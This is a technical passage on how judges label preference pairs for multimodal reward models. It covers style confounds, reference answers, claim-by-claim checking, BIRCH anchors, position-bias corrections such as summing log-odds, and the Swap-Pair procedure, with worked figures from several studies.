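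Even perfect matching has a limit. It prevents a reward model from learning to favour a style, but it doesn't teach the model that style is irrelevant. Suppose the reward consists of a quality score q and a style score s with weight γ:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + γ s(y)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair. If both answers have the same style, γ s(y) cancels out, so the loss is the same whether γ is 0, 1 or -5. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't determine γ, which depends on other things, such as what the model learned in pretraining or the rest of the dataset.

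Training pushes γ towards zero only if the data contain pairs in which the styles differ but don't predict the winner. Suppose the better answer has a true advantage of 1 in log-odds, so it wins 73% of the time, and the reward model has learned this advantage correctly. The table shows the reward model's average loss with and without a style bonus.

| Training pairs | Loss with γ = 0 | Loss with γ = 1 |
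|---|---|---|
| Both answers have the same style | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Styles differ, and the better answer has the favoured style half the time | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Only pairs whose answers differ in style penalise the style bonus. Same-model data include some of these pairs, because a model may use bullet points in one answer and not in the next. But no same-model pair differs in a feature that one model always uses and another never does. In DT2IT-MRM, for example, none of the initial pairs contains both an answer by GPT-5-chat and one by InternVL3.5, so they provide no direct evidence about how to weigh the two models' styles.

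A reward model that is neutral about style only because its training pairs contained no style differences can easily become biased. In the formatting experiment described earlier from *From Lists to Emojis*, a few biased pairs were enough to create a strong preference for lists.

How much this matters depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, it usually compares answers from one model, much as in training. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the answering model can drift towards styles that were rare or absent in the training pairs. The reward model's preferences about those styles are largely a matter of chance. A benchmark that compares different models' answers also depends on preferences that training on same-model pairs does not determine.

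Developers could add pairs that deliberately balance style. They could produce a plain and a formatted version of one good answer and one bad answer, then pair the good plain answer with the bad formatted one and the good formatted answer with the bad plain one. The formatted answer is then the better one in exactly half of these pairs. The same model should write all four versions, and people should check that the rewriting hasn't changed the content.

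Balancing existing pairs from two models is also possible, but it can waste a lot of data. In the earlier audit example, it would discard 600 of the 1,000 pairs, and the link between length and the label would still need a separate correction.

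## Giving the judge a standard other than style

Even when one model writes both answers, a judge has to decide which is better. Zou and colleagues found that multimodal judges often decide mainly from the text, even when they can read the image correctly. Developers can counter this by giving the judge something specific to check, such as a reference answer, a list of separate claims or a corrected version of the answers. They can also train the judge to notice visual errors.

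### A reference answer and six criteria

The judge in DT2IT-MRM is GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues give it the image, the user's prompt, the candidate answers and the reference answer that came with the prompt. The scoring has four steps:

1. The judge examines the image and writes its own complete answer. The instructions mention that the reference answer may contain errors.

2. It gives each of six criteria a weight, depending on how much that criterion matters. The weights add up to 1.

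3. It compares each candidate with the image, the prompt and its own answer, and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10 on each criterion.

4. The total is the weighted average of the six scores:

S = Σ w_m s_m

Here w_m is the weight of criterion m and s_m is the answer's score on it. Accuracy depends on how many details conflict with the image or have no support in it. Helpfulness means doing what the user asked, and completeness means covering the whole request in enough detail. Language quality was described earlier. Creativity includes worthwhile detail beyond the question, and ethics covers safety, privacy and fairness. If a question doesn't call for creativity or raise ethical issues, every answer gets 10 on that criterion.

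A reference answer helps most when the judge can't solve the problem itself. GPT-5.2 may not be able to work out an angle in a diagram, but it can identify the one candidate whose angle matches the reference.

Indirect evidence suggests that giving the judge a reference answer improves the labels. On VL-RewardBench, where judges get no reference answer, GPT-5.2 scored 70.2%, while a reward model trained only on the 337,000 pairs that GPT-5.2 had labelled using reference answers scored 77.7%. On Multimodal RewardBench the figures were 75.3% and 78.8%. The reward model may have outperformed GPT-5.2 because the references made GPT-5.2's labels more accurate. But Zhang and colleagues also discarded pairs on which two rounds of scoring disagreed, which could also have made the labels more accurate, and they didn't test the pipeline without references.

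The references cost nothing extra because they come from existing datasets. However, they limit the choice of prompts, since each prompt needs a known answer.

### How style can still affect the score

Suppose answer A is a short, mostly accurate description of a photograph, while answer B is fuller and better written but contains several false details. The table gives their scores and two possible sets of weights.

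| Criterion | Score of A | Score of B | Original weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness | 8 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Completeness | 6 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Language quality | 7 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Creativity | 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ethics | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Total for A** | | | **8.30** | **7.70** |
| **Total for B** | | | **7.35** | **8.15** |

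With the original weights, A wins by 0.95 points. Each 0.1 of weight moved from accuracy to completeness reduces A's lead by 0.7 points, so a shift of just under 0.14 is enough to reverse the label without changing any score. A judge biased towards full answers can therefore favour them through its choice of weights, even if it scores every criterion fairly.

The weights may also differ between answers. Zhang and colleagues' formula allows each answer its own set, and a judge that scores answers one at a time has to choose the weights again for each one. If A received the original weights and B the changed ones, A's lead would shrink from 0.95 to 0.15. Developers could avoid this by having the judge set the weights once per prompt, before it sees any answers.

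The criteria also let style affect the scores. An answer with more content can score higher on both completeness and creativity, and language quality is a direct judgement of style. Language quality has a weight of 0.1, so a two-point advantage adds only 0.2 to the total. But the pipeline has no minimum margin, so when two answers are otherwise equal, that 0.2 decides which one is chosen.

A simple safeguard would be to discard any pair in which the chosen answer has the lower accuracy score. That would remove the pair above under the changed weights, but it would not help if the judge gave B a high accuracy score because B sounded convincing.

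### Checking one claim at a time

In RLAIF-V, the labelling model never sees a whole answer, so it has much less style to react to. Yu and colleagues score each answer as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions. One claim might be "The clock reads around 11:20."

2. The language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"

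3. A multimodal model looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no". It rejects the claim if "no" is more likely.

4. The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims.

In the bench example, the invented answer contains the claim that the park's name is on the bench. The labelling model only has to check whether the name is there, so the answer's confidence and helpful tone can't influence it. If the model reads the image correctly, the invented answer scores -1 and the honest one scores 0.

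Yu and colleagues compared claim-by-claim labelling with asking the same open model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, for an overall score for each answer. Human evaluators considered the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one in 96.7% of the pairs labelled claim by claim and 66.7% of those labelled from overall scores. These figures count ties as agreement, so if people thought a third of the pairs were ties, choosing at random would also reach 66.7%.

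Training on the claim-by-claim labels also reduced hallucination more than training on the overall scores. The share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's image descriptions that mentioned an invented object fell from 54.5% to 20.6% with the claim-by-claim labels, but only to 53.1% with the overall scores. A smaller labelling model, OmniLMM 12B, still reached 90.0% agreement when it worked claim by claim, and training on its labels reduced the share to 33.0%.

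When Yu and colleagues combined the claims by using the percentage rejected instead of the number, human agreement fell to 83.3%. Padding an answer with obvious truths lowers its percentage of false claims. If one answer has 2 false claims out of 10 and another has 1 out of 4, the percentage favours the first (20% against 25%), while counting favours the second. Counting has the opposite fault, described earlier, of favouring short answers.

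Neither version measures whether an answer is useful. The answer "I can't tell" contains almost no claims to reject, so it can beat a detailed description with one small mistake. An answer can also score well by listing true but irrelevant details. The method is better suited to the problem it was designed for, false statements about images, than to judging general quality.

Claim-by-claim scoring needs many short calls to the labelling model instead of one long one. For the 7B model, Yu and colleagues spent 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs collecting data for four rounds of 4,000 prompts, or about 86 GPU-seconds per prompt, including the time to generate the answers. They also spent less than two hours training a small model to split the answers into claims.

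### Correcting the answers before comparing them

A judge can also write its own standard. Zou and colleagues had each judge answer the question, then compare the candidates with its answer. This made GPT-4o better at rejecting false detail but led it to reject true detail that its answer omitted. Its accuracy rose by 5.5 points when the less informative answer was better but fell by 4.6 points when the more informative one was, and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

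In one such case, the question was what make a car was. Both candidate answers correctly gave Volkswagen, and one added that the car was probably electric or hybrid because it was plugged into a charger. Gemini-2.5-Flash's own answer gave only the make, so the model treated the extra detail as unsupported and chose the shorter answer, which contradicted the human label.

Their method, BIRCH, avoids this by building the standard from the candidates:

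1. The judge corrects each answer against the image. It replaces or removes unsupported claims and notes why. For example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a comment that the exact model can't be confirmed.

2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor.

3. In a separate call, it compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

Every detail in the candidates should now appear in the anchor, either confirmed or corrected. The table shows how often each judge agreed with human labels, in per cent.

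| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: ordinary prompt | Own answer as reference | BIRCH | VL-RewardBench: ordinary prompt | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.1 | 75.8 | 61.1 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 63.2 | 75.1 | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 68.3 | 73.4 | 56.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.6 | 69.2 | 73.4 | 57.6 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 66.2 | 71.2 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
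| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 54.7 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 58.0 | 61.5 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 59.5 | 44.8 | 47.3 |

BIRCH helped every judge on both benchmarks, generally the stronger ones more, probably because they can correct more of the errors. The gains came mainly from pairs in which the less informative answer was better. On these pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 19.0 points to 45.3% and Llama's by 21.4 points to 50.7%, which is still only about chance level.

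Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the anchor. For a question about how many likes a TikTok user had received, one candidate answer gave the correct figure of 5,200 million and the other gave 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong figure into the anchor and then chose the answer that matched it. In other cases the anchor was correct, but the judge still preferred the more informative answer.

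The anchor may also favour fuller answers, because it combines details from both answers. In one example, GPT-4o wrote that its preferred answer "aligns more closely with the reference answer's depth and detail". GPT-4o's length bias was 20.3 points with BIRCH and 16.9 points when it used its own, independent answer as the reference. A developer who mainly wants to remove length bias might therefore choose a different reference from one who wants the most accurate labels.

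BIRCH needs no training, but it roughly doubles the judging time. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one A100, judging a pair took 7.47 seconds instead of 3.87. At that rate, 337,000 pairs would take about 337 extra GPU-hours.

### Training a judge to notice visual errors

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers that differ in what they claim about the image. They took answers from an existing preference dataset and had a strong model check them against the known solutions. The model then listed a few visual details that mattered to each question, such as a colour or a count, and wrote two wrong versions of each correct answer. Both versions change visual details, but one keeps the reasoning plausible while the other also contains faulty reasoning. The final set has about 3,000 groups, each made up of a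 correct answer and its two wrong versions.

The judge has to rank the correct answer first, the answer with only visual errors second and the answer with both kinds of error last. The reward is 1 for a perfect ranking, 2/3 for a ranking with two neighbouring answers swapped, 1/3 for the remaining two orders, and 0 for a completely reversed ranking or a reply in the wrong format.

For each group, the judge writes five verdicts. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then gives each verdict an advantage:

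advantage = (reward - average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes verdicts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

A judge could earn much of this reward without using the image. If it recognised the faulty reasoning from the text and guessed the order of the other two answers, it would earn 1 when it guessed right and 2/3 when it guessed wrong, or 0.83 on average. But GRPO scales rewards by their spread within each group, so this small difference still affects training. If three verdicts earn 1 and two earn 2/3, their advantages are about +0.8 and -1.2, the same as if the rewards were 1 and 0. Once the judge reliably puts the worst answer last, it can improve further only by ordering the other two correctly.

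Park and colleagues tested the result on pairs in which one answer was correct and the other had only visual errors. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, an open judge, got 23.5% of these pairs wrong before training and 14.3% after. They also asked the judge directly about the relevant visual detail. The share of pairs it misjudged despite answering that question correctly fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. The share it misjudged and also misread the image fell less, from 9.4% to 6.7%. So most of the improvement came from the judge making better use of visual details it could already identify.

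The gains were smaller on ordinary answers. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, agreement with people, excluding ties, rose from 62.3% to 64.5% for Flex-Judge and from 66.3% to 69.1% for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. The correlation between the judges' scores and human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466 for Flex-Judge and from 0.419 to 0.457 for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. The gains may have been larger on the test with visual errors partly because it used the same kind of edits as the training data, so the judge could have learned to recognise traces of the editing.

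A further experiment suggests that the altered answers explain only a little of the improvement on the benchmark. Training Flex-Judge on ordinary preference pairs raised its agreement from 62.3% to 64.1%. Training it on the same number of examples with altered answers gave 64.4%, and adding the ranking reward gave 64.8%. The altered answers may matter more for visual errors, but this comparison doesn't measure that.

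Training took eight H100 or H200 GPUs, depending on the judge, and the researchers used proprietary models to help prepare the data. Once trained, the judge needs no extra call per label, so the resources spent on training and data preparation matter less as the dataset grows.

### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

A wrong reference can do more damage than an ordinary judging error because, if the judge relies on it, every pair formed from that prompt may favour the same mistake. Generating more answers won't average that error out.

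Zhang and colleagues' warning about errors lets GPT-5.2 overrule good references as well as bad ones. Suppose references are right 97% of the time, the judge's own answers are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The reference would be right and the judge wrong on 19.4% of prompts, and the reverse on only 2.4%. A judge that often overruled the reference would therefore make the labels worse. Since the judge already writes its own answer, developers could set aside the prompts where that answer disagrees with the reference and have people check some of them.

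Claim-by-claim scoring doesn't need a reference, but it depends on how accurately the labelling model perceives the image. If the model misreads a sign, it will reject a true claim about it. This error affects the comparison only when one answer makes the claim and the other doesn't.

A reference answer to an open-ended question may be correct and still omit most of what a good answer could mention. Yu and colleagues addressed this problem with RefoMB, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images. GPT-4 judges the answers without seeing the image, using a written description that averages 706 words. To produce each description, GPT-4V wrote several versions with different emphases, GPT-4 merged them, and people corrected and extended the result over at least three rounds. Human annotators agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 on MMHal-Bench, which gives GPT-4 less information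 about the image.

Zou and colleagues tried a version that takes much less work, in which the judge wrote its own caption before comparing the answers. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, this changed accuracy by at most about 1.5 points in either direction. In the bench example, the caption left out whether the park's name was visible, so it gave the judge no reason to reject the invented name. A description helps only if it covers the details on which the answers differ. People can write thorough descriptions for RefoMB's 120 images, but they could hardly do so for hundreds of thousands of training prompts.

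Even a perfect description is not enough to judge stories, advertisements or answers to questions about mood, because style is part of their quality. RLAIF-V's method leaves out opinions altogether. Developers can still check the factual claims in such answers, but they need human preferences as the standard for the rest.

### Telling the judge to ignore length or order

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the judge's prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers and penalise unnecessary length. Zhang and colleagues tell the judge that order has nothing to do with quality and that a longer answer isn't necessarily better. They evidently don't rely on this, since they write that scoring several answers together "inevitably" introduces position bias and add a separate step to reduce it.

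The judging prompt in BIRCH also tells the judge to ignore order and length. With that prompt, GPT-4o had a length bias of 20.3 points, and the other four judges for which Zou and colleagues report the figure had biases of 9.2 to 20.7 points. Errors in the human labels may account for part of the measured bias, as explained earlier. The instruction doesn't guarantee neutrality, but without a comparison that changes only this instruction, we can't tell whether it helps a little or not at all.

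An instruction to penalise length can also increase a judge's bias. In Soumik's test, Llama 3.3-70B favoured padded answers and Claude Sonnet 4 disfavoured them, so the instruction would move Llama towards neutrality and Claude further from it. The *Guide* suggests cutting answers to a fixed length instead, but this can remove the conclusion of a long solution, which often shows whether the solution is right.

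Some evidence supports asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict. In Soumik's experiments on text, this raised Claude's result on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, by 7.3 points. It was also the best single strategy for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama on LLMBar, which includes pairs designed to mislead judges. But across the five judges tested, only five combinations of judge and strategy improved significantly on MT-Bench, and Claude's gain was the only one of these that came from required reasoning alone.

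*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes a more elaborate instruction, in which the judge gives a verdict, examines its own reasoning for signs of bias, and then reconsiders. This needs no human labels and can be applied to existing verdicts, but it requires more calls to the model. It also relies on the judge to recognise its own bias without the outside evidence that a reference answer provides.

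A warning is easy to add, so developers can reasonably include one if they test it. They should run the swap test and the padded answers with and without the warning, and keep it only if the judge changes its verdict less often when the answers are swapped or becomes more neutral towards padding.

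## Scoring answers so that their order does not decide

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers may not work, but developers can also choose a scoring procedure that is less sensitive to order. The judge can score all the answers together (listwise), compare them two at a time (pairwise) or score each one alone (pointwise). Seeing several answers at once helps the judge compare them, but their order, and even the presence of other answers, can then affect the verdict.

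### The number of calls

| Procedure | Calls for K answers | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise, one order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pointwise | K | 4 | 8 |
| Listwise and pointwise together | K + 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Pairwise, one order | K(K - 1)/2 | 6 | 28 |
| Pairwise, both orders | K(K - 1) | 12 | 56 |

Four answers form six pairs, so asking about every pair in both orders takes 12 calls, each of which repeats the image and question. If the image and question take up 1,000 tokens and each answer 200, the judge reads 1,800 tokens in the single listwise call, 4,800 in the four pointwise calls and 16,800 in the 12 pairwise calls. In this example, the judge reads about nine times as many tokens for pairwise scoring as for listwise scoring. These counts exclude any reasoning that the judge writes.

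Pointwise scoring has no answer order to correct for, because it scores each answer separately. In pairwise scoring, a developer can use both orders of each pair. Listwise scoring is harder to balance, since four answers have 24 possible orders. A common compromise is to rotate the list, which requires only as many orders as there are answers. With four answers, the rotations ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put every answer in every slot once, but A still comes directly before B in three of them.

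### Adding the two orders together

In the earlier notation, d is the quality gap between two answers in log-odds and b is the bonus for the first slot. A developer who asks in both orders can add the two log-odds for the same answer:

(d + b) + (d - b) = 2d

A constant bonus cancels, and half the sum is the true gap.

Averaging the probabilities does not cancel the bonus. Lee and colleagues queried their judge in both orders and averaged the two sets of probabilities. In the earlier example with d = 1 and b = 2, the average is 0.61. They used such averages as graded labels and trained the reward model with the cross-entropy loss

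L = -[p log σ(Δr) + (1 - p) log σ(-Δr)]

where p is the label and Δr is the difference between the two rewards. This loss is smallest when Δr equals the log-odds of p, so the label 0.61 still shrinks the learned gap to 0.45. If the developer instead halves the summed log-odds and converts the result to a probability, the label is 0.73 and the reward model learns the correct gap of 1.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL* that averaging probabilities also makes the gaps between answers inconsistent. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, so A is better than C by 2. With a position bias of b = 2, averaging turns the gaps of 1 into 0.45 and the gap of 2 into 1.05. The two smaller gaps now add up to only 0.90, so no rewards for the three answers can match all three labels.

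Averaging the log-odds from both orders cancels the first-slot bonus only if the bonus is the same in both calls. Suppose the first slot adds 2 to the log-odds of the longer answer but only 1 to those of the shorter one. If the longer answer's advantage without the bonus is d, its log-odds are d + 2 when it comes first and d - 1 when it comes second. The average is d + 0.5, which overstates the longer answer's advantage by 0.5, so a position bias that varies with length leaves a length bias in the score.

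Summing log-odds also requires the judge's probabilities, and some closed models return only text. With those models, a developer can estimate the probabilities by running the judge several times in each order, or use only the verdicts.

### When the two orders disagree

If the judge gives only a verdict, a developer can drop a pair whose winner changes with the order or record it as a tie. Averaging the two verdicts is the same as recording a tie, since one win each gives a label of ½. Training on a tie pulls the two answers' rewards together. This is right when the answers are equally good, but wrong when position bias outweighed the judge's preference for one answer. Over many pairs like the one in the example, recording ties gives an average label of 0.61, the same as asking the judge once per pair in random order.

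Dropping the pair makes the remaining labels more accurate. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds that they both favour the better answer rather than the worse one are

e^(d + b) × e^(d - b) = e^(2d)

so the bonus cancels here too. It reduces the number of pairs that survive but not the accuracy of their labels. For b = 2, the figures are as follows:

| True gap | Correct labels, one call in random order | Pairs with the same winner in both orders | Correct labels in those pairs |
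|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 23% | 73% |
| 1 | 61% | 29% | 88% |
| 2 | 74% | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | over 99.9% |

This rule discards 77% of the pairs with a gap of 0.5 but only 12% of those with a gap of 4, so the remaining dataset contains mostly easy comparisons. It also exaggerates the gaps. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would learn a gap of 2d instead of d, although it would still rank the answers correctly.

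Zarei and colleagues tried to make the judge's verdicts themselves more consistent. For each criterion, the judge wrote an analysis before comparing two summaries, and it could call them equal. This reduced inconsistent outcomes by 44% to 65% compared with judging without the analysis or the tie option. But the same summary won in both orders in only 8.9% to 29.2% of cases, because the judge mostly called the two equal both times.

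A preference dataset needs winners, so most of these comparisons would be useless as training pairs. When the judge wrote the analysis but had no tie option, 36.8% to 73.3% of cases had a consistent winner. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether those extra winners were right. The summaries were very similar, so many of the ties may have been correct.

### The agreement rule in DT2IT-MRM

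Zhang and colleagues combine one listwise call with a separate pointwise call for each answer, which makes five calls for four answers. GPT-5.2 uses the same weighted criteria both times. The pipeline keeps a pair only if the same answer has the higher score in both passes:

S_list(i) > S_list(j) and S_point(i) > S_point(j)

Suppose four answers receive these scores:

| Answer | Listwise score | Pointwise score |
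|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| B | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| D | 4.5 | 6.4 |

Of the six possible pairs, the rule keeps four: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. It drops the pair A and B because the two passes disagree, and the pair C and D because their pointwise scores are equal.

If A was listed first and gained 0.6 points from its position, the rule prevented a wrong label. But it doesn't rank B above A, so the dataset gets no pair that shows the difference between the two best answers. Averaging the two scores would have kept that pair, with A ahead by 0.05.

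The surviving pairs also share answers, so their errors can be linked. If both passes overrate A, for example, the labels on both of A's pairs may be wrong.

### How much agreement improves the labels

Suppose the listwise scores give the wrong winner in 20% of pairs and the pointwise scores in 15%, and the errors are independent. Both are right in 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%, of pairs and wrong in 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%. So they agree on 71% of pairs, and 3/71, or about 4%, of those labels are wrong. Out of 1,000 pairs, keeping only those where the two agree removes 170 wrong listwise labels and 120 correct ones.

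The calculation depends heavily on independence. If p is the share of pairs that both passes get wrong, and e_1 and e_2 are their error rates, then

share of pairs that survive = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2p

The rule therefore keeps more pairs when pointwise and listwise scoring make the same errors. If every pointwise error were also a listwise error, p would be 15%. The rule would keep 95% of the pairs, and about 16% of those would have the wrong label, slightly more than with pointwise scoring alone.

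The two passes in DT2IT-MRM are likely to share some errors, because the same model applies the same criteria in both. If GPT-5.2 favours confident answers or answers with headings, it can do so whether it judges one answer or four. A wrong reference answer can also cause errors in both passes. The rule is therefore much better suited to removing position bias, which affects only the listwise pass, than to removing style bias.

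In Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, 83% of the pairs survived this filter. If the two passes had error rates of 20% and 15%, that would mean p = 9%, and about 11% of the surviving labels would be wrong. But two independent passes with error rates of only 9% would also agree on about 84% of pairs, and only 1% of those labels would be wrong. People would have to check a sample of the surviving pairs to distinguish these cases. Using an unrelated model for one of the passes should make shared errors less common.

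### When another candidate changes the winner

A judge that prefers A to B should still prefer A after someone adds a worse candidate. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, found that listwise judges often fail this test. In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B picked A from three generated images, then switched to B when the researchers added a fourth image, which had been generated for a different prompt and which the same judge had rated 1.1 out of 10.

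To measure how often this happens, the researchers took the three images that people ranked highest for each of 300 prompts and added a worse fourth image, trying up to fifty in turn. They used only added images that the judge rated clearly below A and B and that lost to both in both orders. They recorded whether the winner depended on which image they added. As a control for noise, they repeated the test with fifty near-identical copies of one worse image. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two results in percentage points.

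| Judge | Winner depends on the added image | Winner depends on the copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 |

The added image itself almost never won, so the judges were changing their minds about the better images.

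These figures count a set if any of fifty attempts changed its winner, so they overstate how common the problem would be in ordinary use. Adding one worse image changed the original winner in 19% to 27% of sets, but adding one of the near-identical copies did so about as often, and a plain grey square almost as often. Listwise winners therefore seem fragile whenever the set changes, and the fifty attempts show that the added image's content also matters. The effect is mostly limited to close decisions. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the difference fell from 22.4 to 8.8 points when the three original images were further apart in quality.

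Averaging over all four rotations reduced the difference only from 31.1 to 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, and slightly increased it, to 24.7 points, for Qwen3-VL-32B. Rotation changes the position of the added image but leaves it in every call.

Chang and colleagues mainly studied judgements of images, with one check on text answers. In that check, Qwen3-VL-8B chose between three answers to each of 486 questions from VL-RewardBench, one of them the added, worse answer. The winner depended on the added answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 9.7% for the control. This 36.2-point difference is larger than any in the table, but it comes from a single judge.

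They also tested one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, with the images that had most affected Qwen3-VL-8B. Its winner changed in 15.8% of sets with these images and in 18.3% when they only repeated the question, so the images had no measurable effect on Claude, although other images might.

Nobody has tested GPT-5.2, the judge in DT2IT-MRM, in this way. If its listwise scores for A and B depend on C and D, the agreement rule should catch many of the resulting errors, because the judge sees each answer alone in the pointwise pass.

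### Comparing two candidates at a time

Chang and colleagues' remedy, Swap-Pair, shows the judge only two candidates at a time, asks about each pair in both orders, and adds the two log-odds. The sum is the margin, and its sign determines the winner. On the same test, the difference fell to between 0 and 1.4 points for all five judges.

The next step is to choose an overall winner from the margins. If the wins form a cycle, counting them can let a new candidate change the winner even though it loses to both leading candidates. Suppose A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 3. Each has one win, so B comes first because it has the highest total margin. Now add D, which beats C but loses to A and B. A and B then have two wins each, and A comes first because it beats B directly.

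Swap-Pair avoids this by first removing any candidate that loses to a rival, if that rival also beats everything the candidate beats. Here B beats both D and C, the only image that D beats, so Swap-Pair removes D and B still wins. The researchers prove that adding such a candidate never changes the winner as long as the other margins stay the same. A developer who only needs preference pairs can skip this step and use the sign of each margin as the label.

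They compared nine ways of asking Qwen3-VL-8B to pick the best of eight images, using 256 groups of images generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The picks were scored by HPSv2.1, a model that predicts people's preferences between images. In the table, 0% matches random picking and 100% means always picking the highest-scoring image. The last column gives results on a separate set with nine images per prompt, scored by human ratings.

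| Method | Calls for eight images | Share of possible gain, HPSv2.1 | Share of possible gain, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating | 8 | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| Listwise, one call | 1 | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| Pairwise, one order | 28 | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Knockout tournament | 7 | 48.7% | 29.8% |
| Repeated tournaments | 21 | 50.1% | 30.4% |
| Pairwise, both orders, counting verdicts | 56 | 56.1% | 35.1% |
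| Listwise, merging the rankings from eight rotations | 8 | 57.8% | 33.1% |
| Listwise, averaging eight rotations | 8 | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Averaging scores over rotations of the answer order took eight calls and did about as well as counting verdicts from 56 calls, but added images can still change the winner.

Swap-Pair uses the same 56 calls as counting verdicts and gains another 8.1 points on HPSv2.1. Most of this gain comes from adding the log-odds, since counting wins by margin without removing any candidates already reached 62.7%. Among highly ranked images, Qwen3-VL-8B chose whichever came first in both orders for 45% of pairs. The margins can still separate these pairs, which counting verdicts treats as ties.

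Swap-Pair can stop early if one image beats all the others, which reduced the average to about 24 calls without changing any pick. Stopping early would also suit a developer who only wants pairs that include the best answer.

The scoring procedure also affected training. Chang and colleagues used the judge's verdicts as rewards to train the image generator with GRPO, then measured how often HPSv2.1 scored the trained generator's images higher than the original's. The rate was 66.4% with Swap-Pair, 63.2% with verdicts from both orders, 62.6% with pairwise scoring in one order, 56.2% with pointwise ratings and 55.0% with one listwise call.

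The one-order version always showed the lower-numbered image first. Because the judge favoured the first slot, the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last, although an image's number had nothing to do with its quality.

These results are for generated images, and the study doesn't test whether Swap-Pair picks better text answers. The argument for adding the log-odds applies to both, but the size of the gain may be different for text.

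### The weaknesses of pointwise scores

A judge that scores one answer at a time has to decide what a 7 means without another answer for comparison, and answers of similar quality often get nearly the same score. When two images' ratings differed by less than half a point, Swap-Pair matched the human order in about 5 percentage points more pairs than the ratings did. When the ratings differed by at least 2 points, the two methods were about equally accurate.

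One remedy for ties is to use the judge's probabilities for every possible score, as Lee and colleagues did in a variant that used the judge's scores directly as rewards:

score = Σ i × P(i)

Suppose a judge gives each of two answers an 8 with probability 0.6, but gives the first a 9 and the second a 7 with probability 0.4. Both would normally get an 8, but weighting each score by its probability gives 8.4 and 7.6. This breaks ties, but it doesn't make the judge better at detecting small differences. Chang and colleagues' pointwise ratings already used this weighting and still did poorly on close pairs.

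Pointwise scoring can also have a position bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, note that a judge choosing from a list of described scores is answering a multiple-choice question. They gave six open judges five score descriptions in ten different orders, so that each score appeared in each place twice. A judge without position bias should choose each place 20% of the time. On one set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

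When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, changing the order of the criteria also shifted the scores significantly in 58 of 60 tests, by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The same effect could occur in DT2IT-MRM, which scores six criteria. If a fixed order raises every answer's score equally, the effect cancels when the pipeline compares two answers. If it affects some answers more than others, using the same order in both passes would produce the same error in both, which the agreement rule can't detect.

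Xu and colleagues compared scores averaged over ten orders of the scoring options with scores from one fixed order. The top-scoring answer out of four changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may just reflect ties, since repeating one fixed order tends to produce the same whole-number score each time. Even so, the order of the scoring options can evidently affect which answer is chosen.

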